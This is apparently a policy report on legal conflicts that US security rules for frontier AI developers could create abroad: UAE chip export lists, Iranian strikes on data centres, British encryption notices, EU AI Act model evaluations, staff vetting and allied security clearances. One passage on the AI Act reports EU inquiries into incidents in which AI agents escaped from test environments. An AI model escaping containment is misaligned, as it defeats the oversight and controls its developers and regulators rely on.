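### The separate list for the UAE

The UAE has had its own rules since July 10, 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a group of favored trading partners for many sensitive goods, but it kept the license requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for named recipients. UAE government agencies can receive chips without a license, but this exception does not extend to state-owned companies. The list also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), but not Anthropic.

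A company missing from the list can ask BIS to add it, and the secretary of commerce is supposed to decide within 30 days. Anthropic could also rent capacity from Amazon or Google, but the exception applies only if the consignee and every end user have approval. The rule does not make clear whether a cloud customer is an end user. When BIS discussed an older control on China in the preamble to the November rule, it called a remote customer with more than half of a data center's computing power an end user. By the same reasoning, a developer that rented most of an Emirati data center might need its own approval.

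G42 and its cloud company Core42 are also on the list, but only until April 6, 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply again to keep their status. The rule does not explain what becoming a US company involves. Registering G42 in Delaware would not change who owns it, so even if the chip rules still treated it as trusted, it would need to remove or mitigate its foreign ownership under the NISPOM before it could get a facility clearance.

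Approval does not override the EAR's controls on particular uses and users, such as section 744.24. If Stargate UAE gave Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, G42 and OpenAI would both need licenses for more chips despite being on the list.

### The Gulf agreements and their assurances

Microsoft and G42 worked out a private model for this kind of cooperation before the governments reached their agreements. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies backed the deal with security commitments to both governments, in what they called an intergovernmental assurance agreement. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft said it could impose financial penalties if G42 broke its promises and enforce them through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts.

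The assurances gave G42 a strong reason to comply, because it needed both Microsoft's technology and Washington's permission to import chips. But penalties come only after a breach, and a court cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. A company's promise also has limited force if its own government orders the company to break it.

President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. The UAE agreement included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as its first gigawatt. In June, American officials had still not decided on the conditions for exporting chips or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

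In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. It said both had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but did not publish them in detail. The same month, xAI announced plans to use a 500-megawatt data center that Humain would develop in Saudi Arabia. Since July 2026, G42 and eight American companies have been able to bring chips into the UAE without a license, under a rule that does not apply to Saudi Arabia.

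OpenAI could also quickly come to depend on the UAE. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE to cost $37.9 billion and be ready around January 2028. Once OpenAI had customers relying on that capacity, carrying out a threat to close the site would hurt both sides, but OpenAI would have fewer alternatives than a government with other sources of income.

How much of Stargate UAE exists today is uncertain. In December 2025, the project's backers expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's profile, updated on November 23, 2026, still lists the site as under construction with no working capacity, and projects that the first two buildings will open in December 2026. However, the profile's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when both buildings were partly built, so neither the capacity figure nor the opening date reflects a recent observation.

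### The March 2026 strikes

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was responding to Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against it. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further harm. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

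Strike damage like Amazon's could also make theft easier. Firefighters, repair crews and replacement equipment have to get into the building quickly, and the security team may not be able to check them as carefully as usual. A spy could take advantage of this regardless of who caused the damage.

In April, Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE could be a target and released a video purportedly showing its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Being near the base might help with air defense, but it also puts the data center close to an existing Iranian target.

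The UAE has since been revising its plans for the whole 5-gigawatt campus, according to six people familiar with the project who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them expected a network of data centers around the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were also considering missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls for the most sensitive data. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned, although it continually reviewed the details. Construction of the first phase was expected to continue.

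Dispersal makes a single strike less damaging but secrets harder to protect. Ten sites of 100 megawatts need ten sets of guards and administrators, and each site that serves users needs its own copy of the weights. Training a single model across distant sites is also harder, because the chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data. A dispersed campus would therefore suit serving better than training, and using it for serving would also be safer for OpenAI's unreleased models.

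Brookings doubts that even expensive defenses would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drones. It also warns that the United States might take on new military commitments to protect data centers it had come to depend on. The host country cannot remove the risk of attack by signing an agreement with Washington, since the attacker is not a party to it.

### Stargate Norway for comparison

OpenAI announced a similar project in Norway in July 2025 with the British data center company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. Nscale and Aker planned to jointly own the site, near Narvik. The first phase was to have 230 megawatts of capacity and run on hydropower, and the partners aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Plans for data centers often change, so the comparison is with the project as announced.

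The layers would be divided much as in Abu Dhabi. Companies other than OpenAI would own the building, and someone with access to the racks could attack the chips in the same way. Encryption, confidential computing and inspections would be just as necessary to protect against criminals, insiders and foreign spies.

The main differences concern the host. Norway is a member of NATO, so a missile attack on Narvik would risk war with the whole alliance. Nscale and Aker are private companies, and the Norwegian government has less to gain from copying an American model than a state building a national AI champion. US law reflects this judgment, since chips for Norway normally need no license. Norway was also in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, so the 7 percent limit did not apply there to a company with a universal authorization.

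The lighter treatment means less American oversight. Without a license, BIS has no occasion to ask how Nscale vets its technicians or who can enter the server halls. An American developer in Narvik would have to write vetting and access requirements into its own contract with Nscale.

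## Conflicts with host-country law

A developer can contractually require its Norwegian host to vet technicians, but a contract cannot exempt either company from Norwegian law. Brookings warns that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence powers, which do not always fit American interests. These powers can conflict with US security rules over who can access a model, which staff to employ, what data to disclose and who controls the business. Most of these conflicts are still hypothetical for AI developers because the US rules that would cause them are not in force, but companies in other industries have faced real ones.

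### Britain's technical capability notices

A US security regime would almost certainly forbid a developer from building a way into its systems for a foreign government, but British law can require one. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can serve a communications company with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied. The police and intelligence services still need separate authority to look at anyone's data.

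Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains who decides whether the UK can impose measures like the one Apple is appealing. The home secretary must consult the company and find the measures necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve that finding. The company can ask for a review involving a board with members from industry and the security services. Its last resort is an appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. American officials have no role at any stage of this process.

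The British government's dispute with Apple became public in February 2025, when the Washington Post reported a notice from late 2024. The notice demanded access to iCloud backups encrypted with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that prevents even Apple from reading them, and it reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple did not build the access. It stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and appealed, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the appeal secret.

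Washington then intervened. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Britain withdrew the notice but soon issued another that applied only to British users. Apple challenged this one too, Singh reported in August 2026 in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal ordered the government to confirm that it had served Apple with a notice. The notice still stands, and a final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

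American pressure therefore protected Apple's American users, but users in Britain still cannot turn the feature on. An AI developer could expect similar help, because the US government would have a strong reason to defend an American model's weights but much less reason to defend the conversations of the developer's British customers.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act defines communications companies so broadly that it probably covers a chatbot with British users. A developer could not avoid a notice requiring access to user data by closing its London office, because the act also covers companies abroad that serve people in Britain. Apple Inc., the American parent company, brought the first case against such a notice. A notice to a developer would mostly concern what users type and what the model answers, so the developer would not have to hand over the model's weights. Apple's objection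 to such access still applies, because thieves can look for any new route into a system.

The secrecy of these notices may cause more trouble than the access itself. A company that receives one cannot legally reveal it without the home secretary's permission, but a defense-style regime would presumably require a developer to report any foreign government's access to its systems. Staff in London could be working on a change they are not allowed to explain to the head of security in California, or she could know about it but be forbidden to tell the US government. The home secretary could solve this by allowing recipients to inform the US government, but a developer cannot count on that permission and might not even be allowed to disclose that it has asked.

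### Model access under the EU AI Act

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose models. *Article 92* goes further, letting the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to judge whether the company is obeying the law when the documents are not enough. The Commission has been able to enforce both articles against these companies since August 2, 2026.

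*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows an evaluation to include access to the source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as the ability to change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

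The Commission's power to have logging turned off conflicts directly with export compliance. Just Security advises laboratories to keep logs, which a developer could also use in a voluntary disclosure to the US government. If the developer turned them off for the Commission, it could no longer show whether the model had given controlled information to a European evaluator.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. They must be independent of the developer, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, but the regulation does not require a security clearance or a particular nationality. A developer can object that an expert does not meet the criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment.

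So far the Commission has only asked for information. It sent the first requests in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned how companies protect their models and use outside testers. On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who said that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels had learned of some from the press. She said investigations were a possible next step.

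The AI Act's coverage of unreleased models is disputed. The act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that some experts think this exemption covers the escapes, while a Commission official argued that the act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. Washington would most want to protect unreleased models, so a narrow reading of the act would remove much of the conflict. The act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so a version of a model adapted for classified Pentagon work should be outside the Commission's authority.

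If the Commission asked for the weights of a released model today, the developer could normally provide them without a US license. Under an order like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the developer would need a license to show the Commission's evaluators anything, even if they flew to San Francisco. The two rules did not overlap, because BIS lifted its controls on Anthropic's models about a month before the Commission's powers took effect.

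The developer would first apply to BIS for a license naming the Commission as the recipient. Meanwhile, it could ask the Commission for more time, which the regulation permits, and propose narrower access. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and evaluators can often test whether a model helps hackers by querying a version that has no safeguards, without having a copy of the weights. Similarly, Microsoft opened a center in Brussels in 2015 where governments can inspect its source code but cannot take it away. A center like this would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer would still need a license to show the evaluators controlled code.

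If BIS refused, the developer would have to compare the penalties. The EU can fine it up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 percent would be $1.5 billion. An executive who willfully breaches US export law can go to prison for up to 20 years. Most executives would rather have their company pay the fine. But even if the company paid, the Commission could also keep its model off the European market. Article 92 makes no exception for a developer whose own government forbids the access.

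American regulators have been on the other side of such a dispute. For more than a decade, China prevented US inspectors from examining the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. The companies and their auditors could not resolve this, because obeying one country meant breaking the other's law. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges, and in August 2022 regulators from the two countries signed an agreement that let the inspectors work in Hong Kong. The EU could make a similar threat, because access to its market is valuable to every large AI developer.

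### Screening and excluding staff

A US rule could require a developer to deny people of certain nationalities access to a model, in London as well as in San Francisco. Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality and national origin as part of race. An employer that removes a Brazilian engineer from a project because of her nationality commits direct discrimination, which a good business reason normally does not excuse. She could take her case to an employment tribunal, which can award uncapped compensation.

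Section 192 of the act makes an exception for proportionate actions taken to safeguard national security, but it does not specify which country's security. A British tribunal would presumably take it to mean Britain's. The employer could argue that the theft of an American model would harm Britain too, which is plausible for a model with serious hacking abilities but less so for an ordinary commercial one. Proportionality would be a further obstacle, because a company that excluded every foreigner from every model would have to explain why it had not vetted individuals instead.

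A developer may do better with another exception, in schedule 23, which allows discrimination by nationality under British legislation or under arrangements that a minister has approved. A letter from BIS does not qualify, but a British minister could approve the arrangements behind it, and the developer would then know its legal position before it moved anyone off a project. This exception covers nationality but not national origin, so it would not protect an employer that excluded a British citizen because she was born in China.

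Defense companies in Canada faced a conflict between the ITAR and local human rights law, because the ITAR at one time led them to consider where workers were born as well as their citizenship. In Ontario, workers filed human rights complaints against General Motors and General Dynamics over jobs at an armored-vehicle plant. In Quebec, a Canadian citizen born in Haiti complained that Bell Helicopter had excluded him from a training program. Both disputes were settled, which gave the workers a remedy but left other employers without a ruling on whether complying with the ITAR was a defense.

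Canada's Supreme Court came closer to an answer in 2015, when it ruled on Bombardier's refusal to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan. Bombardier had refused because US authorities had denied him clearance for training under his US license. The company won because nobody had proved that the US decision was discriminatory. But the court warned that a company could not escape liability by blindly following a discriminatory foreign decision. A US order that named nationalities would supply the proof missing in Latif's case.

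In Australia, contractors including Boeing and Raytheon applied in advance to state tribunals and officials for temporary exemptions from discrimination law so that they could assign staff to ITAR projects by nationality. They generally got the exemptions, but only for jobs involving controlled material. This let them plan their work, but they had to apply state by state and renew each exemption. The state exemptions also did not protect them from the federal Racial Discrimination Act, which covers national origin.

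The United States removed much of the conflict in 2011 by adding the screening option to the ITAR. This change helped companies in every allied country, while Australian exemptions and Canadian settlements had dealt with one employer or worker at a time.

European Union law also restricts employee screening. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows employers to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards. An Irish subsidiary therefore cannot run American-style criminal checks just because its parent's policy requires them. Article 9 gives extra protection to answers about an employee's politics, religion or ethnic origin. Regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent to such checks, because they might lose their jobs if they refuse.

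An employer can process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from EU or member-state law. To screen staff under a US rule, the Irish company would instead have to show that it had a legitimate interest and that each question was necessary. Under this test, it could probably ask a researcher with access to model weights whether a foreign government pays her, but probably could not ask an accountant for a list of relatives in China. The Irish Data Protection Commission would rule first, and it can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

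Just Security proposes a graduated vetting scheme for American laboratories that would also suit European law. Most employees would undergo only checks of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would also answer questions about foreign contacts, and only the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would face an investigation modeled on a government clearance. Because the checks would become more intrusive only as access increased, employers could more easily justify each step to a regulator.

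Keeping vetting findings confidential would be harder. California law lets job candidates request a copy of certain background reports, and a witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they should not show candidates a counterintelligence assessment. The GDPR poses a similar problem because it gives employees a general right to see the data their employer holds about them. Just Security suggests that the US government could keep the sensitive findings and send the developer only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules. Congress cannot override the GDPR, so a developer vetting a researcher in Dublin would depend on Irish authorities and Irish law.

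### US orders for data held in Europe

If somebody stole a model from an American developer, investigators would want to see who had used it and from where, and some of those records might be in Ireland. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud providers to hand over customer data in response to a valid US order, even if they store it abroad. A developer that keeps its customers' chats probably counts as one of these providers. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, and the new law ended that case before the Supreme Court could decide it.

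EU law restricts the disclosure of data to foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company may still transfer the data on other grounds in the GDPR, but it must show that one of them applies. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, sets a similar rule for non-personal data. It requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. Where no international agreement exists, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, including that the order is specific and that a court can review the provider's objections.

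Article 32 binds the cloud provider but not its customer, so a developer that rents servers in France can still give its own weights or source code to American investigators. The French company that runs the servers could not hand over the same files, or its own records of the developer's use, simply because an American agency asked for them.

When a US order conflicts with EU law, an American judge decides whether to enforce the order, European regulators decide whether compliance broke EU law, and nobody has authority over both decisions. The CLOUD Act gives providers a right to challenge an order because complying would break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the act. Otherwise, a provider can only ask the judge to weigh the foreign law as a matter of courtesy between countries. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's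 in 2024. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but still had none at the end of 2025.

Banks have faced this kind of conflict before. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, kept a copy of its data in the United States, and after the September 11 attacks the US Treasury used subpoenas to get its records of international payments. When this became public in 2006, European regulators found that SWIFT had broken data protection law. SWIFT rebuilt its network to keep messages within Europe there, so the US needed another way to get them. Making the disclosure lawful took an agreement between the US and the EU, concluded in 2010, under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request.

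Cloud companies have also tried technical solutions, such as storing data only in Europe or letting customers hold the encryption keys. Storing data in Europe does not by itself protect it from an American order. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. If customers hold the keys to their stored files, the provider has nothing readable to disclose, but a language model has to read a customer's request to answer it. An AI developer could delete requests soon after answering them, but a security regime would probably require it to keep logs of them.

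### Host control over the business

A defense-style regime might require a developer to move its most sensitive research to the United States, or to transfer the rights to a model from a British subsidiary to the American parent. The host government may have the power to block either step. Britain's export controls cover technology that a company sends abroad electronically, including to its parent. If Britain added frontier model weights to its control list, a London team would need a British license or a general exemption before saving them on a server in Oregon.

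Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets ministers intervene in acquisitions. AI is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which buyers must report certain share purchases and wait for approval. The government can review deals over assets too, including source code, algorithms and trade secrets. A minister in the Cabinet Office decides whether to block a deal, attach conditions or undo it afterward, subject to court review.

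In July 2022 the government used the act to block a license that would have let a Chinese company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester, even though no company was being sold. Blocking a transfer from a British AI subsidiary to its American parent would be harder, because the parent could argue that it already controls everything the subsidiary owns. The act could delay the formal transfer of a model, but it does not prevent researchers from changing jobs or moving to California.

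The British government cannot review Google's purchase of DeepMind, which took place long before the act existed, but it could review a later deal that moved DeepMind's technology out of Britain.

Buyers of British defense companies have usually satisfied ministers with promises. When the American private equity firm Advent bought Cobham in 2020, it gave binding undertakings to protect sensitive information and to warn the government before selling parts of the business. An AI developer could offer similar terms, perhaps by keeping a certain number of research jobs in London or giving the British government continued access to its models. Such promises would work only as long as the US government did not order the developer to break them.

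The Dutch government went much further with the chipmaker Nexperia. The company, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and electronics and has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2018. On September 30, 2025, the minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. In his letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of taking steps to move production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign entity of his own outside the group.

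The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites the possible loss of crucial technological knowledge on Dutch and European soil as a reason. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the act neither explains these powers nor sets criteria for using them, which appears to give the minister wide discretion.

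Separately, in October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. In February 2026 it kept these measures in place and ordered an investigation. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that the shares remain the owner's property and that the minister's order played no role in the ruling.

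China retaliated by blocking chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers including Honda had to stop some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The Netherlands suspended the minister's order on November 19, 2025, after 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described the suspension as a constructive step after China had acted to restore supplies. The court's measures continued because they did not depend on the minister.

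By late 2026 courts in the two countries were giving conflicting orders to the same group of companies. China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reported in September that a Chinese court had frozen $318 million in assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker. In early November Nexperia sued its parent, Wingtech. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* puts the claim at $2 billion, a figure from Wingtech, and describes Nexperia as still split along national lines.

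At about the same time, a court in Dongguan barred six parties from selling Nexperia shares or disposing of certain intellectual property, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Dutch administrators had proposed leaving Wingtech in control of the Chinese business and selling most of the rest to outside investors, but Wingtech refused.

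On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech and its managers to stop interfering in Nexperia, after finding that they had undermined its earlier rulings (Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026)). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) adds that Wingtech must also withdraw certain claims in China or risk penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect in China.

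A European government would hesitate to treat an American owner this way. The Dutch government said its order was aimed at one company's failings and not at any other company or country. It also denied acting under pressure from the US government, which had put Nexperia on a trade blacklist around the time the court case began (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Unlike Zhang, a developer that moved research to California would be obeying its own government and would not need to hide the move.

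But the concern that valuable knowledge was leaving Europe would be the same, and the Dutch law applies whatever the owner's nationality. The United States could also retaliate at least as effectively as China did, for example by restricting European access to American models. If the Dutch case is a guide, a minister might give in to that pressure within weeks, while a court case brought by local managers or shareholders could last years.

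### Which conflicts have a way out

The table ranks the conflicts from easiest to hardest to settle. The ranking assumes that a US security regime applies to the developer and that the host country enforces its own law.

| Conflict | What could settle it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Screening European staff for foreign contacts | A policy that asks more of people with more access | The developer |
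| Excluding British staff by nationality | Ministerial approval in Britain, or a US rule that accepts screening | One government |
| EU requests for documents or limited model access | Negotiated terms and, if necessary, a US license | The developer, the Commission and BIS |
| US orders for data held in the EU | An agreement on disclosure | The United States and the EU |
| Secret British notices | Permission to inform Washington | Britain and the United States |
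| EU demand for weights that BIS refuses to release | An agreement on evaluations; otherwise the developer breaks one law or leaves the market | The United States and the EU |
| US order to move research that the host orders to stay | A political settlement | Both governments |

A waiver is most useful when a government can grant it before the developer has to act. Australian contractors could lawfully assign their staff from the day they received an exemption, whereas a British employer that relies on the national security exception does not find out whether it applies until after an employee has sued. For the same reason, a developer would be better off with a BIS license that already covered the Commission's evaluators than with a promise of fast processing once the Commission had set a deadline.

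When the United States and another government make conflicting demands, companies have tended to obey the United States. After Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total, which had sought a US waiver and failed to get one, left its Iranian gas project despite the EU ban because it could not risk losing access to American banks and investors. An American developer would have even less freedom to side with Europe, since its executives, its chips and most of its money are in the United States.

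Total was able to leave Iran, and a developer that cannot satisfy the Commission can likewise withdraw its model from the European market, though it would lose the revenue. Withdrawal does not help when the host country forbids the developer to take its research abroad. The developer could close the office and lay off the researchers, but the code and the rights to the model would still belong to a company subject to the host's courts, and many of the researchers might take jobs with a local competitor.

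## How allies recognize each other's security

Defense companies avoid many conflicts between American and host-country law because allied governments accept each other's security checks. The US government cannot clear a laboratory in London under the NISPOM, but the British government can clear it under its own rules, and the US will accept that clearance for classified work. An AI developer could use this system today, but only for information that a government has classified, and most model weights are unclassified.

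### From the first agreement to the first delivery

Suppose the Pentagon hires an American developer to adapt a model on classified data, and the developer wants engineers at its British subsidiary to do part of the work.

The two governments must first have a general security agreement. Britain and the United States signed theirs on April 14, 1961, and later treaties published by the UK government still rely on it. Such agreements require each government to give the other's secrets substantially the same degree of protection, according to the eCFR, and they limit how the recipient may use the information or pass it on. They don't oblige either government to share information. The United States does not publish a full list of its partners, because some have asked for confidentiality. *International Division*, an archived US Department of Defense page from 2012, gives the total as more than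 68 governments.

An industrial security annex extends the agreement to companies. The British one dates from April 18, 1984. Canada calls its own versions bilateral security instruments, and the Government of Canada's *International security* describes them as a way for Canadian companies to get classified contracts abroad. The paperwork is similar across allies because every NATO member of the time except Iceland joined a working group in 1986 to standardize it. By 2012 the group had written 20 documents setting out common procedures, according to *Field Operations*, another archived Pentagon page.

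The developer also needs two separate permissions from its own government. An official must agree that the information may go to Britain, and the State or Commerce Department must authorize the export. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* requires the export authorization before the companies negotiate a subcontract.

Next, the developer asks DCSA to verify that the London site has a British clearance. DCSA accepts verification only through government channels, so the developer cannot just get a copy of the certificate from its own subsidiary. The request lists the site, its security contact, the contract and the level of clearance. British officials then confirm the clearance in writing, or process the site if it has none. The developer must repeat the request every year. American inspectors are not involved, because British authorities oversee the site under British law.

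The subcontract must include standard security clauses. Under these clauses, the subsidiary may not give the information to a third party without authorization, must report any loss to the British government, and may not use the information for any other purpose without the US government's prior written consent. The last clause would restrict AI researchers in much the same way as the ITAR's limits on new uses of technical data.

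Classified material then travels through channels that both governments have approved. DCSA's *International Transfers* assigns the handover to a designated government representative on each side, who signs for the material. A cleared employee can carry Secret material by hand if DCSA permits it, but must keep it in sight for the whole journey and may not leave it in a hotel safe. That might work for a storage drive holding one finished model. A team that exchanges new versions every day would need an approved network link. The NISPOM allows one through a secure communications plan, which the governments can approve as part of the program's security instructions.

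Engineers need approval to meet in person. A recurring authorization normally lasts up to a year and lets the visitor arrange each trip directly with the host site on five working days' notice. British engineers who visit California apply through their embassy. The US government can approve the visit, refuse it, or decline to decide because the visit does not support an American program. In the last case, the visit can still go ahead if the developer has an export authorization and the British government has vouched for the visitor.

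The US recognizes a British engineer's clearance while she works for a British company, but she cannot use it to get ordinary access if she takes a job at the California office rather than visiting. Her employer can attach the British certificate to an application for a limited access authorization, which allows access no higher than Secret, but DCSA still requires a new background investigation as deep as the one it uses for Top Secret. The exception is classified NATO information, which she can see in California for a specific NATO contract if her government certifies her clearance.

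### What a London site would need

Britain calls its approval of a site a facility security clearance (List X in older documents). A company needs one to keep information classified SECRET or above on its own premises. As in the United States, the company must have a sponsor with classified work to assign, usually a government department or another cleared company.

The company appoints a board member responsible for security and a security controller who manages it day to day, and both are normally British citizens. Government advisers check the building, the locks and alarms, the computer systems and the company's owners. The customer supplies a security aspects letter, which lists the classified parts of the contract and the classification level of each.

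A company can get a British security clearance even if its parent is American. Until 2021, a consortium led by the American company Lockheed Martin ran the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. Google's or OpenAI's British subsidiary could presumably qualify on similar terms if it kept the cleared work separate from systems that staff in California can access.

Everyone who works on government contracts goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a recruitment check of identity, employment history, right to work and unspent convictions. It does not count as a clearance. Regular access to SECRET material requires a Security Check, which adds a credit check and a search of the Security Service's records. Regular access to TOP SECRET requires Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about the applicant's finances, relationships and habits.

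Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for five years before a Security Check and ten years before Developed Vetting. This would exclude many AI researchers, who often move between countries. A Canadian who joined the London office two years ago might have to wait three more years for a Security Check, even if she had no worrying contacts.

Britain, unlike the United States, does not generally require citizenship for Security Check clearance. A Brazilian researcher who had lived in London for six years could get it. That clearance alone would not let her see the Pentagon's data, because the United States releases information to Britain and not to Brazil. The developer would need American consent to give her access, and might find it easier to staff the project with British citizens.

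The developer could limit these security requirements to one floor of its London office. Perhaps 20 engineers would need clearances, but the newest commercial model would remain outside the secured area, as it would under an American clearance.

### Exemptions from export licensing

A clearance shows that a site can protect information, but it does not replace an export license. The US government has eased licensing for a few close allies through separate exemptions. It also relaxes one ownership rule for companies from the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal category covering the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

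| Arrangement | What it removes | Who can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exemption (ITAR 126.5) | Licenses for many unclassified military items | Canadian government bodies and registered Canadian companies | Many excluded items; use in Canada |
| AUKUS exemption (ITAR 126.7) | Licenses for most military items and services | Registered American companies and authorized users in Britain and Australia | A list of excluded technologies; items must stay in the three countries |
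| License Exception STA (EAR 740.20) | Licenses for many sensitive dual-use items | Recipients in about three dozen friendly countries | The recipient signs a statement; BIS excludes some items |
| Industrial base treatment of FOCI | A national interest finding before access to the most sensitive secrets | American companies with allied owners under a special security agreement | The agreement itself still applies |

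The AUKUS exemption, named after the 2021 security partnership among Australia, Britain and the United States, took effect on September 1, 2024. It would let a developer and its London subsidiary exchange technical data for a targeting model without a technical assistance agreement, if the parent had registered with the State Department, the subsidiary had become an authorized user, and the data was not on the excluded list. That list includes some missile, stealth and nuclear propulsion technology. To become authorized users, British companies apply to the Ministry of Defence, and the State Department then enters the approved ones in its licensing system. If the data is classified, the NISPOM also requires a US official to authorize a transfer under an ITAR exemption in writing.

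Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is the license exception that might matter for ordinary AI research. If BIS put model weights back on its control list, it could make them eligible for STA. The London office would then sign a statement that it understood the controls, and the parent could send it the weights without a license. But BIS decides separately for each kind of item whether STA applies. STA would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because license exceptions generally do not apply to the end-use controls that BIS cited in its letter.

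The ownership rule lets a British-owned company such as BAE Systems, Inc. see the most sensitive secrets without the extra finding that a French-owned company would need. A frontier developer with an American parent would benefit only if a British or Canadian investor gained control of it.

### What the allies changed in return

Canada's exemption is the oldest. The State Department removed most of it in 1999 because it feared that companies were passing American military technology through Canada to other countries. Canada responded by amending its Defence Production Act and starting the Controlled Goods Program in 2001. The program requires companies that handle military goods to register and to assess the employees who have access to them. Washington then restored most of the exemption.

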